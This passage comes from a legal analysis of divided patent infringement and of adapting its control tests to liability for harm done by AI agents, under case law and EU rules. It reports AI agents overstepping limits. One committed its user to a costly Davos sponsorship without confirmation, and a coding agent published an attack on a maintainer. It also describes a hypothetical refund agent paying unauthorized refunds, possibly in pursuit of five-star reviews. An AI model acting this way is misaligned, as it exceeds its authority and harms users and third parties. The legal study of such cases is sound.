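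The hostname is strong evidence that Limelight set the manner of performance, because customers couldn't substitute one of their own. The written guidance looks weaker, since Thomson had also instructed its bidders. The court answered that Limelight's customers "do not merely take Limelight's guidance and act independently on their own", citing testimony that the service would be unavailable to customers who did not follow the precise steps. The court listed this under manner or timing, but it supports conditioning just as well, because customers had to follow the instructions to get the service.

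*Muniauction* would probably come out differently today. Thomson's bidders could not bid without entering their data, and presumably they had to enter it in the form that Thomson's system accepted. The judges in *Akamai* did not overrule *Muniauction* by name, but they did overrule earlier decisions to the extent that these formed the basis of the narrower panel ruling they were replacing. A defendant who cites *Muniauction* today to show that controlling access and giving instructions can never amount to direction or control has a weak argument.

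### Attributing steps, not wrongs

Courts had been calling this "vicarious liability", a term the Federal Circuit described in a footnote as a "misnomer". Vicarious liability requires someone else to have committed a complete wrong, such as an employee's careless driving. Limelight's customers had committed no such wrong, because tagging a picture does not by itself infringe a patent. The court attributed the tagging to Limelight and added it to the steps Limelight had performed itself, and only the combined steps infringed the patent.

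The judges still kept vicarious liability as a model, because both bodies of law have to decide when one party's activities count as another's. They also compared their rule with one from copyright law, under which a party that profits from someone else's infringement is liable if it has the right and ability to stop or limit it. Unlike their rule, the copyright rule requires that someone else has committed a wrong.

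A patent owner suing a company like Limelight therefore does not have to show that any customer did something wrong or even knew of the patent. Attribution also does not establish infringement if a step is missing. If Limelight's customers had tagged their content but nobody had performed one of the other steps, Limelight would not have infringed even if all its customers' acts were attributed to it.

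### How loosely courts can read conditioning

Limelight had a signed contract and a service that would not work without the tagging. Two decisions in 2017 required much less.

In *Eli Lilly v. Teva*, the patent covered a treatment in which patients took folic acid themselves and a physician performed the remaining steps. Klarquist reports that the Federal Circuit attributed the patients' step to the physician, who told them to take the folic acid, made treatment conditional on it, and prescribed the dose and frequency. *Travel Sentry, Inc. v. David Tropp* (2017), on the legal research site Midpage, cites the decision for the point that conditioning needs no legal or technical prerequisite. The patients in *McKesson* had also been free to act or not, but the court in that case had treated their freedom as decisive against attribution.

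The defendants were drug companies, not the physicians, and the court held that their proposed labels would induce the infringement. The claim of indirect infringement against the companies required a direct infringer, and attribution made the physician one.

*Travel Sentry v. Tropp* involved luggage locks that open with the traveler's own code or key, or with a master key. David Tropp held patents on a method of inspecting airline luggage fitted with these locks. In its last two steps, a screener recognizes a mark on the lock and, if necessary, opens the lock with the master key. The screeners worked for the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA). Travel Sentry licensed its mark, a red diamond, to makers of locks and luggage, and gave the TSA master keys and training under a memorandum signed in 2003. The TSA promised only a good-faith effort to use the keys. In the trial court's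 view, either the memorandum or the practice could end without the TSA owing anyone anything. The court found "simply no evidence" that Travel Sentry influenced the TSA's actions, and stressed that the agency faced no consequences for ignoring the company's directions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Federal Circuit Clarifies Akamai Standard for Divided Infringement* (2017).

The Federal Circuit disagreed, largely because it defined the activity more narrowly. The trial court had considered luggage screening in general, which Congress requires and the TSA would do anyway. The Federal Circuit considered only the screening of bags that carry Travel Sentry's mark, which the TSA opens with Travel Sentry's keys. According to Midpage's summary, the TSA could open those bags without breaking the locks only if it performed the last two steps. The law firm Sughrue adds that the TSA's benefits included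 fewer claims from travelers and a better public image, so a benefit need not be money or access to a service.

On the question of manner or timing, the keys, the training and the mark together left the TSA only one way to get that benefit. According to Justia's *Travel Sentry, Inc. v. Tropp* (2017), Travel Sentry could also stop or limit the TSA's use of the method by ending the agreement, ceasing to replace lost or damaged keys, or redesigning future locks so that the old keys would not open them.

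Most products deliver a benefit only if people use them as designed. A kettle, for example, boils water only if its owner fills it and switches it on, as the manual explains. If conditioning is read this loosely, the law would attribute the boiling to the kettle's maker. *Travel Sentry* probably doesn't go that far. The court called the relationship with the TSA unique and partnership-like, and Travel Sentry kept supplying keys and could withdraw them, whereas a kettle maker's part ends with the sale. According to the opinion as quoted in IPBiz's *Appellant Tropp prevails at CAFC in Travel Sentry case* (2017), the court only set aside the ruling in Travel Sentry's favor and sent the case back, because a reasonable jury could have found for Tropp. Tropp eventually lost on a different ground when the Federal Circuit, in February 2022, upheld a ruling that both of his patents were invalid, as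 the law firm PCK's *Maker of Travel Locks Fails to Revive Patents on Appeal* reports.

In other decisions in Klarquist's digest, the conditioning argument failed. In *Medgraph* (2016), doctors and patients could use the defendant's system without performing all the steps of the patented method, so the defendant had not made its use conditional on them. In *IBM v. Booking Holdings* (2019), a travel company's app included an instruction to store certain information on the user's device, but the court did not attribute the storing to the company. IBM had given up its argument about benefits, however, and the decision is not precedential, so it only weakly supports a general rule about software that sends instructions to other software.

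### Supplying part of a system

A patent can also claim a *system*, a set of components that work together. Anyone who "uses" a patented system without permission infringes, which raises the question of who the user is when a vendor runs the servers and a customer runs the device that connects to them.

*Centillion v. Qwest* (2011) concerned a billing system split between Qwest, a telephone company, and its customers. Qwest processed billing data in its back office, and customers could install Qwest's software on their own computers to manage the results. The Federal Circuit held that to use a system is to "control the system as a whole and obtain benefit from it". A party has this control if it can put all the parts to work together, even if it doesn't physically control each one. The customers were therefore the users, because the system did nothing until they sent a query or subscribed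 to monthly reports. Their use did not count as Qwest's, because Qwest provided software and technical help but the customers alone decided whether to install and run the software.

A jury reached a different result on similar facts in May 2021. NCR sold NCR Silver, a service that let shops and restaurants design the screens on their cash registers. NCR ran the servers, while the merchants supplied their own internet connections and, in most cases, their own tablets or computers. CloudofChange owned two patents on such a system, and the jury awarded it $13.2 million. The trial judge upheld the award. The judge accepted that the merchants used the system, but attributed their use to NCR under *Akamai* because NCR's contract required them to maintain internet access at their own expense.

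In *CloudofChange, LLC v. NCR Corporation* (2024), the Federal Circuit reversed that decision and vacated the verdict. Limelight had performed all but one step of a method, so attributing that step to it completed the method. NCR had not used the system at all, so CloudofChange had to show that NCR directed or controlled the merchants in using the whole system, which meant subscribing, downloading the app, and building or editing screens with it. Requiring them to have an internet connection was far from enough. CloudofChange also pointed to NCR's gains, such as subscription fees, transaction data and advertising. The court replied that the relevant benefit is the one the system exists to produce, here a finished or edited screen, and the merchants received it.

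In *The Federal Circuit's Divided Path on Divided Infringement*, Dennis Crouch explains why courts treat method and system claims differently. A method is a series of separate actions performed over time, so a court has to find someone responsible for each action. A system's components work as a unit, so a court looks for whoever puts the unit into service.

CloudofChange challenged this distinction in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Section 271(a) prohibits unauthorized "use" of a patented invention without setting different rules for methods and systems. CloudofChange also argued that merchants who had already paid for the software and hardware had no real choice about getting an internet connection, and that suing thousands of sandwich and pizza shops one by one was impractical.

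The argument has some force, because Limelight's customers also signed up of their own accord and Limelight was still held liable. But they did the tagging after signing up, on terms Limelight set. CloudofChange needed to attribute to NCR, among other things, the merchants' decision to sign up, which NCR did not control. A worse consequence of the distinction is that liability could depend on how a patent is drafted. If two patents covered the same product, one as a method and one as a system, a court might attribute the customer's part to the vendor under the first but not the second.

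The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on May 5, 2025, after NCR waived its right to respond, according to the docket for *CloudofChange, LLC, Petitioner v. NCR Corporation* (2025). This left the verdict overturned, as Bloomberg Law's *NCR Cements Dodge of $13 Million Patent Verdict as Justices Skip* (2025) reported. A denial does not mean that the justices agreed with the Federal Circuit, and it sets no precedent.

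CloudofChange also made its case harder by dropping every other theory before trial, including the claims that NCR had induced the merchants to infringe or had made or sold the patented system. The decision therefore doesn't show that a company supplying most of a system is generally safe from patent claims.

### What a court asks, and where arguments go wrong

The table follows the order in which a court would need the answers.

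| Question | Evidence that answers it | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| Does the claim cover a method or a system? | The wording of the claim | Trusting the label. In *Lyda* (2016) the court treated a "system" claim as a method because it recited the same steps |
| Did someone perform every step, and who performed each one? | Activity logs, manuals, testimony from engineers | Arguing about control when a step is missing |
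| Was the other party an agent, or under contract to perform the step? | Agency agreements, service contracts | Treating any contract between the parties as a contract to perform the step |
| What did the other party want, and could it get that without the step? | Contract terms, and tests or testimony on what happens if someone skips the step | Describing the activity too broadly, as the trial court did in *Travel Sentry* |
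| Who set how or when the other party performed the step? | Assigned names, keys, doses, compulsory instructions, engineers' visits | Relying on advice that the other party could ignore, or assuming that only supervision and penalties count |
| Did the parties form a joint enterprise? | Proof of all four elements, such as shared profits and equal votes | Stopping at close cooperation |
| For a system, who put the whole to work and got the intended result? | Records of who subscribed, installed and started it | Proving control of one component, or counting the vendor's revenue as the benefit |
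| If one party directly infringed, did another induce or assist it? | Labels, advertising, and messages that show knowledge or intent | Dropping this theory before trial |

A patent owner needs some of this evidence, or at least specific allegations, when filing suit, because *Lyda* also held that a complaint must state facts from which a court could reasonably infer direction or control, or a joint enterprise. In *Nalco* (2018), a complaint survived because it alleged that the defendants had directed a facility to perform the test that used the patented method.

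The second row of the table can be hard to fill in when a computer performs the step. A person may run one company's software on another company's processor, and any of the three might legally "perform" the step. Klarquist notes that the *Akamai* line of cases does not resolve this. In *IBM v. Booking Holdings*, the candidates for performing the storing step were the user, the device and the maker of the browser.

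## Adapting tests of control to harm done by AI agents

Under the *Akamai* rule, a company is responsible for a step that someone else performed if the company made a benefit depend on that step and established how or when the other party performed it. The Federal Circuit wrote this rule to interpret one section of the Patent Act, so it does not govern claims that an AI agent caused a loss. The rule is still worth adapting because it was designed for acts that cause harm only in combination.

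### What has to change

A patent lists its steps in advance, but no such list exists for harm. In *Akamai*, the parties agreed on who had done the tagging, and tagging mattered because it was one of the patent's steps. The late refunds depended on the marketplace ordering the fine-tuning, the contractor choosing the chats and the system provider connecting the payment service, but also on customers complaining and sellers listing goods. A claimant could make almost any party look like the one in control by choosing which of these acts to count.

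The swapping experiments suggest a better criterion, which is to count an act if the harm would not have happened, or would have been much rarer, without it. This alone is too broad because it would count the sellers' listings, without which the agent would have had nothing to refund. The list therefore also needs a cutoff, such as including only acts that shaped what the agent would do or was able to do, which would keep ordering the fine-tuning but exclude listing a jacket for sale.

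Patent law also differs from negligence law in that direct infringement doesn't require fault, so attributing an act to a defendant can be enough to establish liability. Once the customers' tagging counted as Limelight's act, Limelight infringed, regardless of what it knew. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must also prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the marketplace told the contractor exactly which chats to use, so that a court attributes the choice to the marketplace. The sellers would still have to show that a reasonable marketplace would have chosen differently.

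Attributing two acts to the same company can widen what a court examines, though it does not make careful acts careless. If the fine-tuning and the payment connection both count as the marketplace's acts, the court can ask whether the marketplace should have had them tested together, which the contractor could not have done.

The hardest mismatch is that the patent test attributes the acts of persons, and an AI agent is not a person. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that, unlike a human agent, an AI agent does not agree to be controlled. Conditioning makes even less sense for software. Limelight could refuse to deliver a customer's content, but the marketplace has nothing to offer or refuse its agent in return for following the refund policy.

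Patent courts usually treat what a machine does as the act of a person or company, but they have had trouble deciding which one. SiRF made GPS chips and ran a server that predicted satellite positions, which receivers containing its chips used to work out where they were. According to the Federal Circuit's *SIRF Technology v. ITC* (2010), the US International Trade Commission found that SiRF controlled the people who used the receivers. The appeals court upheld the finding of infringement for a different reason. It read the patents as covering actions that a single party performed, so infringement didn't require anyone to control the users (quoted in 717 Madison Place's *Divided Infringement Standard Still Evolving*).

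Later decisions instead favored companies that had only sold a device. In the *Order Granting Motions for Summary Judgment of Non-Infringement*, a trial judge who had struggled to reconcile *SiRF* with another decision ruled for Apple, HTC and two phone networks, which had sold preprogrammed phones. In *Ericsson v. D-Link* (2014), the Federal Circuit refused to hold a seller directly liable when the customer's device performed the entire method.

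The same dispute would arise with an AI agent, but more parties could be said to have performed the act. The agent paid the refunds from the marketplace's account, using the system provider's software and a model that may have run on the developer's servers. A court could spend a long time deciding which party "performed" a refund. It is easier to apply the test only to the human and corporate acts that shaped the agent, and not to the agent's own acts.

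### An adapted test

No court appears to have applied the *Akamai* test to harm done by an AI agent. The version below is an analytical proposal, not a statement of the law.

1. Which human or corporate acts shaped what the agent would do or was able to do, such that the harm would have been absent or much rarer without them?
2. Who performed each act? That party answers for it.
3. Did another party direct or control the act? It did if the actor was its employee or agent, or if it contracted for that particular act. It also did if it made access or a benefit depend on the act (conditioning) and set, or kept the right to set, how or when the actor performed it (manner or timing). Members of a joint enterprise answer for one another's acts.
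4. Considering all the acts attributed to a party, and what it knew or should have known, did it breach a duty to the person harmed? Under strict liability, did those acts make the product defective?

Patent law uses attribution to find a single infringer. Here, attribution adds another responsible party, and the party that performed the act remains responsible for it. Whether either party is liable depends on the fourth question.

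For example, suppose the marketplace had offered a $5 coupon to every customer who rated a chat on its five-star form within a day. The contractor later trained the model on the highly rated chats, so the ratings contributed to the late refunds. The marketplace made a benefit depend on rating and set both the form and the deadline, so the ratings count as the marketplace's own acts. The customers did nothing wrong by rating chats, just as Limelight's did nothing wrong by tagging pictures. If the marketplace had only displayed a rating button, nobody would have directed the ratings, but the marketplace would still be responsible for its decision to have the model trained on them.

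The third question goes further than *Akamai* by counting a right that a company kept but never used. Otherwise, a company could escape attribution by choosing not to use it.

### Employees, contractors and authority

Tort law has used a control test for much longer than patent law has. An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, but someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. Yao, following the Restatement (Third) of Agency, distinguishes employees from contractors by whether the principal controls the means and methods of the work or specifies only the result.

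If a court treated an AI agent as a worker, it would have to decide whose worker it was. A customer who types a request for a refund has almost no control over how the agent handles it, so Yao would compare the customer to someone who hires a contractor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a deployer probably has enough control if it keeps the power to configure, constrain and terminate the agent. These conclusions are compatible, and in the refund case they would make the agent the marketplace's worker rather than the customer's.

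The power to terminate is weak evidence of control over methods, since a customer can dismiss a plumber without controlling how the plumber works. Much better evidence is the power to configure an agent, because instructions, permissions and memory settings largely determine how it works. But several companies may share that power. The marketplace wrote the refund policy, while the system provider built the software that gave the policy to the model and selected the accompanying notes. A court might find that each company controlled part of the method.

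Comparing AI agents to contractors also leaves a gap, because the victim of a careless contractor can sue the contractor, but no one can sue an AI agent. Yao would fill this gap by holding the developer or deployer liable if it gave the agent its abilities without adequate limits, much like a company that equips a contractor with dangerous tools. This may be good policy, but it doesn't follow from the contractor rule, which only explains why the hirer isn't liable.

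Because of the contractor rule, the adapted test attributes to a party only the *particular* act it contracted for. If the marketplace ordered a fine-tuned model and let the contractor choose the chats, the test attributes ordering the fine-tuning to the marketplace and choosing the chats to the contractor.

Agency law also holds principals liable for wrongs that they authorized or later ratified. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) treats this rule as a helpful guide for AI, although an AI agent is not legally an agent. According to FKKS, a principal can authorize an act implicitly, for instance by repeatedly letting an AI agent perform a type of task without intervening. The marketplace's policy ruled out late refunds, so the marketplace probably had not authorized them in June. If staff noticed them in July and did nothing, the marketplace would find it harder to deny that it authorized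 the August refunds.

To ratify an unauthorized act, a principal must knowingly accept its benefits. The marketplace arguably did that if it kept debiting the sellers after learning that the refunds broke its own policy. Under *apparent authority*, a principal is responsible for an act if the principal's own conduct led a third party to reasonably believe that the agent had permission. This doctrine would help customers keep their refunds, but it would help the sellers less because they never dealt with the agent.

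Courts can also treat the supplier of an AI system as its customers' agent. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent to proceed (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). FKKS considers the ruling significant because it suggests that a vendor can be directly liable, not only the company using its system.

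The ruling came before trial, so the court decided only that the claim could proceed. The federal employment discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, which gave the applicants a legal basis for suing that the sellers don't have. But the reasoning could matter outside employment law. The court focused on the fact that employers had handed over the work of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. A system provider whose product decides on refunds would have similar difficulty claiming that it only sells a simple tool.

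### Effective control and overall control

A comparable problem arises in international law when a government backs an armed group. Article 8 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility attributes the conduct of a person or group to a state if that person or group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The article does not define how much control is enough, and international courts have disagreed about it.

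In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice declined to attribute the contras' violations of humanitarian law to the United States. The contras were rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and the United States had financed, trained and equipped them. Attribution would have required the United States to have had *effective control* of the operations in which the violations took place. The court still held the United States responsible for its own acts, including laying mines in Nicaraguan waters and arming the contras.

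The appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal applied a looser test, *overall control*, in *Tadić* (1999). Under this test, if a state finances or equips an organized armed group and helps plan its general military activity, the group's acts count as the state's, including acts the state did not order. For individuals and unorganized groups, the tribunal still required specific instructions or later approval. In 2007 the International Court of Justice rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility, reasoning that it stretched the connection between a state and the conduct too far.

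These rules do not apply to private companies, but a very similar choice between tests arises for AI agents. A deployer nearly always equips its agent and plans its general work, so under a test of overall control the deployer would be responsible for almost everything the agent did, including acts that broke its instructions. Under a test of effective control, the sellers would have to show that the marketplace controlled the handling of the late refunds specifically, which would be hard if nobody there knew about them.

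The adapted test is closer to effective control because it attributes one act at a time. It would be too narrow if attribution were the only way to hold a defendant responsible. In the Nicaragua judgment, the court avoided this problem by examining the American government's own acts separately, and the second question of the adapted test likewise examines a company's own acts.

### Yao's framework and the Davos sponsorship

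Yao starts with the log of the interaction between a person and an agent, rather than with the companies, and classifies the step that caused the harm. If the person controlled every step, the agent was a tool and ordinary product law applies. If the person set a goal and the agent chose the means, Yao applies the contractor test. If the agent gave advice that a person then carried out, the rules on professional negligence and misleading statements apply. Yao calls the remaining category *autonomous drift*, in which the agent pursued something nobody had asked for.

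One of Yao's examples comes from a March 2026 report in The New York Times. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent wrote to people involved in the event, bargained with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or roughly $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organizers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

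Yao proposes four questions that a court could answer from the log.

| Question | Answer in the Davos case |
|---|---|
| Did a person set an overall goal? | Yes, a speaking slot or meetings at Davos |
| Do declared subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step as a means to an end? | Probably, since sponsoring an event is one way to gain access to it |
| Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions it had? | The request did not cover a large payment, but the agent's settings might have |
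| Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible, legally consequential or harmful to others? | Yes, it committed Heyneman to a payment while he slept |

Given these answers, the sponsorship was an unauthorized means to an authorized goal, so Yao applies the contractor test. Heyneman would be responsible only if he had controlled or knowingly approved the means. The developer, tool provider or deployer might be liable for letting the agent make financial commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent unrestricted authority to sign contracts, he might bear part of the loss.

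When no chain of subgoals connects an agent's goal to the harmful step, Yao applies the rule on *frolic and detour*. A delivery driver who stops for coffee is on a detour, and the employer remains liable for the driver's accidents. A driver who takes the van to another city to see friends is on a frolic, and the employer is not liable. Yao treats such drift by an agent as a frolic, so the user is not liable and the developer is strictly liable for a design that allowed it. Yao's example is a companion chatbot that starts encouraging self-harm though no instruction led it to do so.

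The framework is attractive because most of its questions are about recorded facts. But Davos is an atypical tort case because the loss fell on the user himself, and the organizers' claim depended mainly on whether the agent had bound him to a contract. That is a question of authority, which the contractor test does not answer because it deals with liability for torts.

It may also be hard to tell from a log whether an agent used an unauthorized means or pursued a new goal. The late refunds could be an unauthorized way of resolving complaints, which calls for the contractor test, or a sign that the agent had begun to pursue five-star reviews, which would be drift. The choice matters because drift makes the developer strictly liable, while the contractor test can make the deployer liable. The agent's written reasoning might mention reviews, but that text is unreliable evidence of why it acted.

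Drift is a particular problem when someone has changed the agent since its release, and none of the four questions concerns such changes. If the contractor's fine-tuning gave the agent its new goal, strict liability would make the developer liable even though it released a model without the fault. The adapted test would at least cover the contractor's choice of chats and the marketplace's order. It adds less in the Davos case, because the user and the companies each answer for their own acts and there is no sign that one directed another's.

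### Whether adaptive agents are beyond control

Yao assumes that existing doctrines are adequate once courts have good logs. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that agency law fails altogether for modern AI because "the essential elements of control and legal status are simultaneously absent." In their view, a principal's control weakens when a system interprets goals, devises its own strategies and adapts as it works. They call this behavior *fluid agency*, a term from their companion article *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026). The system also lacks the legal status it would need to serve as an agent.

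In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates subordinate agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user asked for something lawful and could not supervise the copying, the developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the agents. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* likewise finds that control diminishes as a task passes to subagents, which are further from the person in charge. But it assumes that the principal exercises enough control for vicarious liability, which Mukherjee and Chang dispute.

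They are right that nobody controls each choice an adaptive agent makes. But someone decided to let the system create subagents, and to let those subagents browse and copy without asking permission. A court can attribute these decisions to people without attributing the copying itself to them. Another of their examples, a Cruise self-driving car that dragged a trapped pedestrian in October 2023, supports their argument even less. By their own account, the car misread the collision and carried out a preprogrammed maneuver to pull over. People designed that maneuver, so the case does not show that control had disappeared.

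Their argument is stronger when an agent has learned from hundreds of conversations and nobody approved the result. They would still allow human liability in such cases, with courts examining the system's goals, predictions and safety features as indirect evidence of human fault and mapping each party's contribution on a graph.

Mukherjee and Chang also warn that liability may fall on the nearest human, regardless of how much control that person had. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. That was a criminal case, but a civil court could make a similar mistake about an employee who has to approve hundreds of refunds an hour. The employee formally controls each payment, but whoever set that pace limited how carefully the employee can check it.

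Unpredictability makes negligence rules, as well as tests of control, harder to apply. Kolt notes that the Restatement limits a principal's liability for negligence to foreseeable harm, and doubts that this limit suits highly unpredictable agents. If nobody could have foreseen what an agent would do, the victim might receive no compensation, even though the companies knew in general that agents can go wrong.

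But only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have put deployers on notice of it. That answers much of Kolt's doubt about whether a deployer owes a duty of care. Yao points out that foreseeability does not help to choose between defendants, because the marketplace, the contractor and the system provider could all have foreseen that an agent might pay the wrong refunds.

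### Whether control tests reward companies for not controlling

If liability depends on control, a company can reduce its liability by controlling its AI agent less. Kolt quotes this objection from the legal scholar Matthew Oliver, who applied it to operators of AI programs. Suppose two marketplaces use the same agent. One writes detailed refund rules and has staff review a sample of decisions every day. The other tells the agent to keep customers happy and never checks its decisions. Under a simple control test, the careful marketplace is more likely to be liable.

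The Federal Circuit could tolerate a similar loophole in *BMC* partly because patent owners can draft better claims. The sellers could not have used better drafting to avoid a loss caused by software they had never seen, so the loophole would do more harm in tort law.

One reply is to impose a duty to control. A company that lets a risky system run unsupervised may be negligent for doing so, and the less it supervised, the stronger the case against it. Yao discusses a coding agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer in February 2026 after its contribution was rejected. The operator had reportedly given it broad freedom, written minimal prompts and not reviewed the post. In Yao's view, the operator's liability depends on how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether there were warning signs. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, supports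 this approach by preventing anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A claimant still has to establish a duty and a breach.

Yao would define the duty mainly through a design requirement that an agent describe any high-risk action and get the user's confirmation before taking it. A user who knowingly switched to an autonomous mode could take on part of the responsibility, though not for every legally serious act that followed. Yao concedes that people may get used to approving every request. If so, confirmation requests could shift blame to users without preventing much harm.

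Another reply is to base liability on the *right* to control, whether or not anyone uses it. The law firm Hunton notes that *BMC* itself cited with approval a comment in the older Restatement (Second) of Agency about "control or right to control". The comment gives the example of a full-time cook, who is an employee even if the employer never interferes with the cooking. By the same reasoning, the marketplace that never checks has as much control as the careful one, because it has the same right to change the agent's instructions or switch it off.

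Companies could respond to such a test by giving up the right to control an agent. For example, the marketplace might agree that only the system provider can change the agent's settings. The provider would then still hold the right, and FKKS expects courts to look closely at contracts that disclaim responsibility when a company controlled the agent in practice. A test based on this right fails when nobody keeps it. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't stop a stranger from running them, so its liability could rest only on its decision to publish and how careful it was beforehand.

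The third reply relies on negligent selection and supervision. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal is liable for harm caused by its own carelessness in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, the supervision needed depends on the stakes, so an agent that designs a public library and orders the materials needs more supervision than one that books a holiday. If an AI agent selects other agents, a poor selection is more likely to count as the principal's failure of supervision.

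This reply removes most of the incentive not to supervise, but the sellers would have to prove that reasonable supervision would have prevented their loss. In the refund case they probably could. Refunds were late on 12% of eligible complaints, so a reviewer who checked 50 randomly chosen decisions on those complaints would have had a 99.8% chance of finding at least one late refund. If the rate had been one in 10,000, the same check would almost certainly have found nothing, and the marketplace could argue that supervision would have made no difference.

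*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that holding the human principal liable deters nothing where preventing the harm was impracticable. Liability could still compensate the victim, but the principal's control would no longer justify it. Strict liability or insurance would be a more honest basis for compensation.

Kolt would assign responsibility based on each party's ability to prevent the harm and resources to remedy it. The first criterion covers most of what is useful about control, and it also applies to a company that could have prevented the harm but did not. The second could make a wealthy developer pay for a small contractor's carelessness. That may be the only way to compensate the sellers if the contractor is insolvent, but the developer's wealth is a weak reason for leaving the loss with it if the contractor can pay.

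## What the law assigns to developers, deployers and users

To find the responsible party with a control test, someone has to work out who decided what. A role-based rule settles part of that question in advance. In many countries, for example, the keeper of a car has to insure it no matter who drives it, and that duty passes to the buyer when the car is sold. To work like this, a law has to define the roles, attach duties or liability to each, and set out when a party moves from one role to another. Movement between roles is the hard part for AI agents, because a company that changes an agent after release can take on a role it didn't expect.

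### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines a *provider* as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not anyone pays for it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*. A *deployer* is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes, according to the definition reproduced in springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*.

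In the refund case, the developer is therefore the provider of a model, the company that built the agent is the provider of a system, the marketplace is a deployer, and the marketplace's customers have no role.

The heaviest duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and grading exams. Systems also count as high-risk if they are safety components of products covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, build in logging and human oversight, and check that it conforms to the Act before selling it. The deployer has lighter duties, which include following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system and monitoring how it runs. Annex III doesn't list refunds, so the marketplace's agent is probably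 not high-risk.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes amendments made in July 2026, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
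- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the new purpose makes it high-risk.

Suppose the marketplace reconfigures its customer-service agent to rank job applicants. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the marketplace becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it rewrote only the standing instructions. A contractor that fine-tunes a model could also become a provider, as an "other third party", but only if the result is a high-risk system. The Act treats general-purpose models separately, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses a threshold of one-third of the computing power for deciding when a modifier becomes the provider of a new model.

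Once a new provider takes over, the initial provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must still give its successor technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. The initial provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and it could leave the marketplace with a provider's duties but without access to the information it needs to fulfill them.

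None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems connected with the products in Annex I from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* lists the part of the Act containing Article 25 under these later dates. A type of system lawfully on the market by then gets a grace period, which ends if someone significantly changes its design. As of June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

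### Who counts as a manufacturer

Authorities enforce the AI Act with fines and other measures, but the Act does not entitle an injured person to compensation from a provider. The European Union's Product Liability Directive does, and it relies partly on the roles defined in the AI Act. A recital, which is an explanatory paragraph before the binding articles, treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer under the Directive.

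A breach of the AI Act can also help a claimant, because a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule is presumed defective. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks the logging functions the law requires. A company with no logs to disclose could therefore still face that presumption if the law required its agent to have a logging function.

The directive covers software as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It excludes information, such as the content of an e-book or bare source code. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for the software's defects. The recital on open-source software describes openly shared source code, so courts may have to decide whether the exclusion covers a model whose developer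 publishes only the weights.

A *manufacturer* is anyone who develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name or trademark on it. A company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, so if the marketplace had built its agent in-house, it would be both manufacturer and deployer. It might also be a manufacturer if it bought the agent and presented it to customers under its own brand, as companies often do with customer-service software. The directive gives no role to a deployer that does none of these things, or to an ordinary user.

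A party that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. Unlike the AI Act, the directive does not then release the original manufacturer, which can still be liable for a defect that existed when it sold the product.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU. If there is neither, a company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch can be liable instead. A distributor becomes liable if the victim asks it to identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month. These rules spare victims from having to sue an unknown software company outside the EU.

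### How long a manufacturer keeps control

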